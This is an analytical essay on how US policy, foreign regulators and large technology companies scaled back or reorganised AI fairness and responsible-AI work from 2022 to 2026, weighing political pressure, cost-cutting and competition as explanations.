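Comparing a model's results by group can expose disparities that its overall accuracy hides, as it did with the hospital software that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Upturn (2023), a technology and civil rights group, gave the example of models the Internal Revenue Service used to choose which taxpayers to audit. Testing had found ways to reduce the models' pronounced racial disparities.

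Upturn complained that a draft of Biden's memo let agencies exempt themselves too easily, and M-25-21 still has that weakness. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows.

OMB also shortened the list of AI uses it presumes to be high-impact. The list no longer includes protecting elections or a range of uses in education, such as detecting cheating or influencing admissions. These education uses can still fall under the general definition, which covers access to education, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

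The administration defends its new memo, M-25-21, mainly on grounds of speed. The White House said it would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while keeping strong protections for civil rights. The complaint about bureaucracy had some basis. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, had found that agencies and vendors had difficulty navigating the growing body of AI guidance on top of existing purchasing rules. The group describes the new memo as similar to its predecessor but more flexible.

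Simplicity is a good reason to merge two overlapping categories but a weaker reason to drop the comparison between groups. That comparison can, however, be expensive for an agency that doesn't record applicants' race. Supporters of the change could also argue that the duty to correct any disparity that "decreases equity" had no clear limit and might have led an agency to treat people differently by race. OMB could have met that objection by keeping the comparison and narrowing the duty to correct disparities.

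### The standards institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. In January 2023 it issued a framework for managing the risks of AI, which included fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the characteristics of trustworthy AI (NIST, 2023). The framework has never required anyone to make AI fair. As Friedler and Selbst note, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company that tolerates a great deal can follow the framework and change very little.

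NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 to develop tests for AI. The institute worked with a consortium of outside researchers and companies, whose members received a new research agreement in early March 2025. Smith (2025), drawing on a report in Wired, writes that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs, while the new one gave priority to "reducing ideological bias", echoing Trump's January order.

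Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from members' objectives. The difference matters because researchers can continue work that has only been dropped from a list of skills. Neither account identifies a project that stopped, but NIST was telling its partners which research it valued. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

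Pressure also came from outside the government. On March 7, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked the institute and its consortium for documents containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias". It also requested any document from the previous two years with "bias" in the same paragraph as "AI", "model" or "systems". That search would turn up political material if there was any, but also a great deal of routine statistics, because "bias" is the ordinary technical word for a consistent error.

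Besides the "woke AI" controversy, the institute faced the threat of layoffs in February 2025, during cuts across the federal workforce. Fortune (2025) linked the possible layoffs to the administration's preference for innovation over regulation, and noted that the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's scientists and their work on AI. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

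The White House issued the next instruction in its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, the day Trump signed the order against "woke AI". It told NIST to revise the risk framework and remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice about this instruction and the revision in progress.

How much the revision changes will depend on how NIST interprets the word DEI. The 2023 framework uses the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when it discusses the workforce that manages AI risks, and it separately covers harmful bias in how systems perform. NIST could follow the Action Plan's wording by deleting the workforce language and leaving the material on bias almost untouched. If it also removed the advice on measuring harmful bias, companies would lose a shared reference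 for ordinary fairness work, although they could keep using the 2023 text.

NIST has changed other terms more quickly. After Trump signed an order about "super intelligence" on September 29, 2026, the institute began using that term in its communications, according to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*. It was taking public comments until October 6 on a new framework for evaluating AI systems.

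### Withdrawn guidance and cancelled grants

Soon after Trump took office, federal agencies removed some of their advice on AI discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment-discrimination law, took down its AI guidance, including a 2023 document on checking hiring software for disparate impact. The Labor Department removed the advice for federal contractors that Biden's order had required. AI was hardly the main target of the Labor Department's removal, because Trump had also revoked the 1965 order on contractors' hiring that the advice explained. Employers must still obey the employment statutes, but they have less official help working out how those statutes apply to software.

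Research funding for AI fairness was similarly caught up in a much larger campaign against DEI. NSF had funded fairness research under presidents of both parties. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it started a $20 million programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. In October 2024, Republican staff working for Senator Ted Cruz listed 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2 billion, that they said promoted DEI or related ideas. On April 18, 2025, NSF announced it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on DEI and misinformation.

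By the end of May NSF had ended more than 1,400 grants worth about $1 billion. This figure is a poor measure of the cuts to AI fairness research, because it covers every field of science, and the largest share of the cancelled grants was in education. It also combines different kinds of work. A project that measured a medical model's errors by race could have looked like DEI to a reviewer searching for certain words, but it is different from a project that recruited more women into computer science.

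Researchers and states challenged the cancellations in court, with mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August a judge in New York refused to restore NSF funding for a group of 16 states. In a case about health research, the Supreme Court then ruled five to four that claims over cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant.

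In February 2026 a federal appeals court let key orders in the wider campaign against DEI stay in effect while litigation continued, according to USC Dornsife. Universities that depend on federal money therefore have a reason to avoid research that officials might label DEI, even if none of their grants has been cancelled.

### The 2026 campaign against university research

Some conservatives believe the cuts did not go far enough. In 2026 Defending Education, a group that campaigns against what it considers political indoctrination in schools, published a report on universities and AI. Casey Ryan, the group's investigative reporter, told The Center Square that many universities had only "pretended to backtrack" on DEI. Ryan argues in *The Hidden AI Battle For America's Classrooms* that these universities intend to use public money to influence technology companies through research and training,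 so that AI tools already incorporate DEI when schools adopt them. The article asks state and federal officials to intervene and notes that private universities also receive federal grants.

*DEI is trying to take over AI* (Mac Ghlionn, 2026), a commentary on the report, lists three ways this could happen: through lessons that teach children what AI is, tests of whether AI is "fair", and rules universities recommend for how AI should behave.

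The complaint about tests has some basis. For example, the academic benchmarks for difference awareness treat a contested view about affirmative action as a correct answer, so a developer that trained a model to score well on them would be adopting that view. Taxpayers can reasonably ask whether public money should pay for that, and researchers can respond by stating which benchmark questions depend on values.

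A ban on funding everything called "fairness" would also stop research that finds plain errors. *Gender Shades* was a university study, as was much of the work on hiring preferences and political slant in language models, which critics of "woke AI" cite themselves. Officials who want to protect that research would have to judge projects by what they measure, not just by their titles.

### Britain, Canada and the European Union

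Britain made a similar change at almost the same time. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, as Fortune reported. The announcement came days after a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI.

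The timing makes American influence plausible but does not prove it. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to avoid arguments about bias, but the government presented the change as a decision to concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, which had been central to the institute's work since it opened in 2023. The change applied to only one research body. Britain's Equality Act still prohibits indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, and requires public authorities to consider equality when they make decisions, including decisions about software.

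Canada's federal government has kept a system that resembles the American memos. According to Friedler and Selbst, a department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire about the stakes, the risks to people's rights and how reversible the decision is. The answers produce a score, which the department can lower by taking precautions. Higher scores bring stricter requirements on matters such as inequality, notice and human oversight, and the riskiest systems need approval from the Treasury Board, the Canadian counterpart of OMB. Departments must publish their assessments. The policy dates from 2019, long before the dispute over "woke AI".

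The European Union goes further, because its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers private companies as well as governments. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights along with health and safety. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect and reduce them. In some cases they may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to do so. American agencies have no equivalent duty under M-25-21.

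Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. European companies had also asked for more time. The Trump administration's attacks on EU technology rules in general may have helped the case for delay, but there is little sign that the objection to "woke AI" did. The same proposal would make fairness work easier by letting more developers use sensitive data to look for bias.

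## What happened to companies' responsible-AI teams

The best-known cuts to companies' responsible-AI teams came before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the companies mostly attributed them to costs or reorganisation. Since then, several companies have removed references to diversity from their websites or ended diversity programmes, and Google cited Trump's orders when it did so. There is much less evidence on whether companies have reduced their technical fairness work.

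### Conflicts and cuts before 2025

Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and biased training text. Google executives demanded that she retract it or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying. According to Fortune, she said Google then fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

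Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her a month later, accusing her of moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google also put its fairness researchers and engineers under one executive, Marian Croak, who described a field in conflict over basic terms and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Google kept the teams, but other researchers could see that criticising its main technology might put their jobs at risk.

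Twitter's ethics team had published unflattering results about the site with the company's approval. In 2021 it reported that the site's automatic picture cropping favoured white people and women, and that the site's ranking gave right-leaning politicians more reach than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half the staff a week later, including nearly all of this team. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. He began attacking "woke" AI the following month, so he may have been glad to see the team go, but layoffs on that scale would have threatened the team anyway.

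Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. It also reported that Microsoft had since laid off the remaining members while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. In a recorded meeting about the reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed".

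Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules. In 2024 Microsoft reported that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350, though not all full time. Counting only the team that closed would therefore exaggerate the decline, but the total does not show how many people worked on fairness.

Amazon's streaming service Twitch cut its ethical AI team in March 2023. In November Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said those employees would continue to work on responsible development. In January 2024 Google moved most of the staff who checked new projects against its AI principles into its trust and safety division.

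### Congress asks for companies' records

Fairness work came under congressional investigation in 2025. On March 13, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025). He wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor speech. He sought five years of communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*.

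Engadget and the Associated Press called these demands subpoenas, but the committee's announcement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, describes them as letters. A company can refuse a letter more easily than a subpoena, which Congress can enforce.

The 16 companies are the ones that signed Biden's voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024. Those commitments included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. xAI had not signed, which probably explains why it received no letter.

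Jordan's question was legitimate, because officials who pressed companies to suppress lawful opinions could have violated the First Amendment. But his request also covered ordinary technical advice. An engineer's email asking a federal agency how to test a hiring tool for racial gaps would count as a communication about algorithmic discrimination. Workers who knew that Congress might read their messages had a reason to write fewer, though the letters alone do not show that any company dropped a test.

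The committee wrote to ten technology companies again in March 2026, this time including xAI. The letters concerned the companies' contacts with European regulators over speech rules, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

### Google's hiring goals and vocabulary

In February 2025, Google told staff that it was dropping some of its diversity hiring targets, and it gave a political reason. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had set a target in 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, of increasing the representation of underrepresented groups among the company's leaders by 30% by 2025. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that Google said it was evaluating changes "required following recent court decisions and executive orders" because it was a federal contractor.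 Under one of Trump's orders, a contractor could be liable under the False Claims Act if it had a DEI programme the government considered illegal.

Google also deleted a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion from its annual report to investors. But in March Pichai told employees that a diverse workforce was the best way to serve users around the world, according to Black Enterprise. These changes covered hiring across the company. They may eventually affect who joins a fairness team, but they do not require engineers to stop comparing error rates.

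Google then edited the web page of its Responsible AI and Human-Centred Technology team, which researches safety, bias and explainability. Greenberg's *Google Scraps DEI Language from Responsible AI Page* lists "marginalized communities", "underrepresented groups" and "equity" among the deleted terms, and notes that Google replaced some terms with vaguer ones such as "varied". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, discovered the edits. It had earlier found similar changes to the page for a Google fund for start-up founders, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team’s mission statement, removing equity focus*.

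Google also changed the language of some internal research, a person with direct knowledge told The Information. The company gave employees who studied users of its devices a list of words to replace, and told them to write about "build for all" and "universal design" instead of product equity and inclusion. They also had to correct old studies or restrict access to them.

Under either name, a researcher can test whether a phone camera works for people with dark skin. Restricting access could do more harm, because a team designing the next camera may not find out what an earlier team learned. The account relies on one unnamed person and is about research on devices, so it is weak evidence about the teams that train Gemini.

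In August 2025, People of Color in Tech reported that Google had dropped 58 organisations from a public list of groups that its government affairs team funds (*Google Removes Over 50 DEI-Related Nonprofits From One Of Its Funding Lists*). It was unclear whether Google had also stopped funding them.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI

Other large AI companies changed their DEI policies at about the same time, apparently for different reasons. Microsoft laid off a DEI leader in July 2024, according to a Business Insider report cited in *The Tech DEI Backlash* (2025). That was six months before Trump returned to office, although activists were already campaigning against corporate DEI. Amazon halted some programmes in December 2024, after the election, and Meta ended its main DEI programme in January 2025, shortly before the inauguration.

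Meta and Amazon may have been preparing for a government they expected to be hostile. They may also have welcomed a chance to drop programmes they no longer wanted. OpenAI removed diversity language from its hiring pages, but it is hard to compare with Google or Meta because it had no large central fairness team like theirs.

None of this shows what happened to the people who test AI systems for bias. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) describes companies' diversity data as incomplete and increasingly hard to find, and Wired reported in November 2025 that Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing workforce diversity figures. Those figures covered race and sex, not how many employees did fairness work. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) says that many companies scaled down or renamed their responsible-AI programmes "under economic or political pressures", but does not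 separate the economic pressures from the political ones.

### What happened to the technical work

Google's published principles suggest that fairness became less prominent without disappearing. In 2018, "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" was one of seven objectives for its AI. In February 2025, Google replaced the list with three broad headings and made avoiding unfair bias part of a longer sentence about testing and safeguards. It also dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that the executives who announced the changes cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The change to the weapons policy suggests that Google was not only trying to avoid the word "woke".

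A year later, Richardson and King (2026) announced in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that Google's approach to responsibility was now "fully embedded within our product development and research lifecycles". The announcement describes testing, safeguards and "emerging risks" but never uses the words "fairness" or "bias". This fits a change in emphasis that had already begun, though a short blog post is weak evidence of what a company tests.

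The test results in developers' system cards are better evidence. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both include results from BBQ, a widely used test for stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes two people and asks which of them did something bad. In one version, the text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it's unknown. Another version includes the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype.

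OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model did about as well as its predecessor o3 when the text didn't contain the answer, but slightly worse when it did. Both companies published these results after Trump's order against "woke AI", so neither had concluded that it must hide this kind of test. But the BBQ bias test dates from 2021 and a small team can run it automatically, so a company could keep reporting results after losing the specialists who would design a new test for hiring decisions.

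Some earlier fairness work is also hard to undo because it is built into ordinary products. Google adopted a scale of skin tones developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk and used it to improve how its image tools portray darker skin. Monk told the Associated Press that the scale was already in dozens of products at Google and elsewhere (*Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*, Broadband Breakfast, 2025). He called Google's wish for its products to work in India, China and Africa "kind of DEI-immune". He was less confident about new projects, whose funding could fall "when the political mood shifts" and companies are hurrying products to market.

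Changes to models' political answers are a separate matter, because a company can rewrite its rules on neutrality without closing a fairness team.

### How the work depends on individuals

Interviews with responsible-AI workers help explain why the teams were easy to cut. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or privacy concerns. The sample may therefore underrepresent workers at the most secretive companies, and it cannot show how common any problem was.

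The ethics workers said that most product teams were friendly but that few had to follow their advice. Product managers controlled time and money and faced launch deadlines. If a fairness test required new data, an ethics worker might have to persuade the product team to pay for it. Many teams also asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when changing it was expensive.

Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and an ethics worker who wanted to slow a product down had to justify the delay. One intern had to look for evidence that harm linked to the platform would cost the company more than reducing user engagement would, but he never found evidence that strong. Some product teams also feared that fairness changes would make their models less accurate, although a worker who often heard this objection said that accuracy did not fall in practice.

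Frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics workers without formal power relied on personal contacts, and a reorganisation could cut those ties even if nobody meant to weaken fairness work. One man who had started his company's ethics programme left because he expected to have to act as a whistle-blower without protection.

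Google's new vocabulary has a precedent in these interviews. A researcher who had worked at several companies said that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers because "that's a loaded word", and instead offered to help them make a better product. Ali and colleagues recorded this before Trump's second term, so some fairness workers had already chosen neutral language to get their work accepted. They did so to persuade colleagues, however, which is different from being given a list of forbidden words.

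*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, gives a more hopeful picture of responsible-AI work. It covers 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build AI at companies. Most of the studies used interviews. Early ones often found that companies tested for fairness only after a public scandal or because one employee cared about it. Many studies published after 2023 described regular procedures, specialised jobs and tools that developers used routinely.

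The same review found that more than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Workers still reported too few staff and too little time, and start-ups had even more trouble than large companies. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people judge such programmes, but these complaints reflect poorly on the industry. Research takes time to publish, so most of the review's evidence must come from before Trump's return, and people who lost their jobs were probably harder for researchers to find than people who kept them.

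Deng and colleagues report that workers often win support for fairness projects by citing existing or expected regulation. By withdrawing its guidance on AI discrimination, the federal government could have indirectly weakened these teams, since they could no longer cite that guidance to managers. Workers at American companies that sell in Europe can still cite the EU's AI Act.

There is little direct evidence from workers since the backlash. *From Diverse Origins to a DEI Crisis* (2025) analysed 59 online posts about changes in the software industry. Eleven described revised DEI programmes. Only four described job cuts or reduced hiring, and the writers did not blame all of these on the backlash. People who post about such changes are not a representative sample, and most software workers do not work on AI fairness.

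### Whether the old teams were effective

Some people inside the companies thought the responsible-AI teams were achieving nothing, in which case closing them would do little harm. One director whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had never consulted his company's fairness team. He argued that a small team could not audit every product and that each product group had its own standards. He also said that fairness problems rarely arose at his company, but outside researchers had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

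Critics on the left instead complained that companies employed ethics researchers mainly for appearances, which they called "ethics washing". A survey cited by Ali and colleagues found that 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. On this view, managers were at fault for giving the teams no authority, and closing a team would only make its lack of authority public.

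The review by Deng and colleagues also describes technical mistakes. Some practitioners deleted sex from the data and assumed this removed any bias, even though other information can stand in for sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Critics who dismiss fairness testing as a ritual can cite cases like these.

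The teams also had successes, such as the skin-tone scale and Twitter's finding about image cropping. Google's Gemini pictures do not clearly support either side. Google had a large responsible-AI organisation in February 2024 and still released a tool that drew Black soldiers in Hitler's army. If employees warned of the problem before the launch, as some told Pirate Wires, Google needed people with the power to delay a product more than it needed a larger team.

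Moving fairness workers into product teams could solve this problem or make it worse. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, which is easier for someone who works beside the engineers. But that person may also report to a manager whose success depends on launching on time. A central team is more independent but has less influence over daily decisions.

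### Explaining the decline

Five explanations have some support. A company could test them with records that outsiders seldom see.

| Explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Political pressure | Messages from before a cut that mention Congress, federal contracts or activists, and deeper cuts to fairness staff than to privacy or security staff |
| Cost-cutting | The share of fairness staff laid off, compared with other teams that bring in no revenue |
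| Competition | Fairness tests that managers shortened or skipped to meet a launch date |
| A turn to security and catastrophic risk | Staff and money moved from fairness to work on cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| A move into product teams | The number of tests run, faults corrected and launches delayed before and after the move |

Cost-cutting is a better explanation for the 2022 and 2023 closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, which all laid off thousands of people in those years. Federal pressure cannot explain closures in that period, because the Biden administration was encouraging fairness work. Cost-cutting could also cause future cuts. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a Reuters report that Meta's leaders decided to reduce team sizes by 60% because of AI, before Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. A cut like that would shrink a fairness team whether or not anyone had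 criticised it as "woke".

The recorded meeting at Microsoft is good evidence that competition contributed to the cuts, because an executive gave it as a reason at the time. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people and did not work on race or sex, so hostility to DEI can hardly have been the reason. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fairness teams faced the same commercial pressure as other teams that could slow a launch.

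There is weaker evidence that the turn to catastrophic risk caused the cuts. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Google published rules for models that might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and neither company set a comparable limit for discrimination. These rules show what the companies considered most dangerous, but a growing company can hire security experts without dismissing fairness researchers. Evidence that the companies moved resources from fairness to security work would make this explanation much stronger.

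Meta and Microsoft both said that the work continued in product groups. The timing is consistent with this claim, since Deng and colleagues found more routine fairness testing in studies published after 2023, when several central teams had closed. But they did not track whether people from the closed teams kept doing the same work, and many who joined a product group may have ended up building the product instead.

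Political pressure is the best explanation for the end of Google's hiring goals, because the company itself cited the executive orders. It probably also explains why Google reworded its responsible-AI page within weeks. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told Michigan Public (2025) that demands to undo protections seen as "woke" were "freaking tech companies out". His remark suggests a motive, but a worried company could reword a web page without changing its fairness tests. No company has published evidence that it cancelled a technical fairness test for political reasons, though few would have a reason to publish such evidence.

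Budget pressure can also cause layoffs while politics influences which team is cut. A manager who has to cut costs may choose the team that executives are least willing to defend, and after January 2025 that was more likely to be a team with "equity" in its description.

A reorganisation at Google in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what has happened to responsible-AI teams. In August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the company was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

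*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the move came during a wider restructuring, which followed delayed models and the departure of prominent staff. The move may therefore have had nothing to do with fairness or the White House, but it still fits poorly with Google's statement six months earlier that responsibility was embedded in product development. How much the move matters depends on whether the 90 people can still test models before release and delay a launch when they find a fault.
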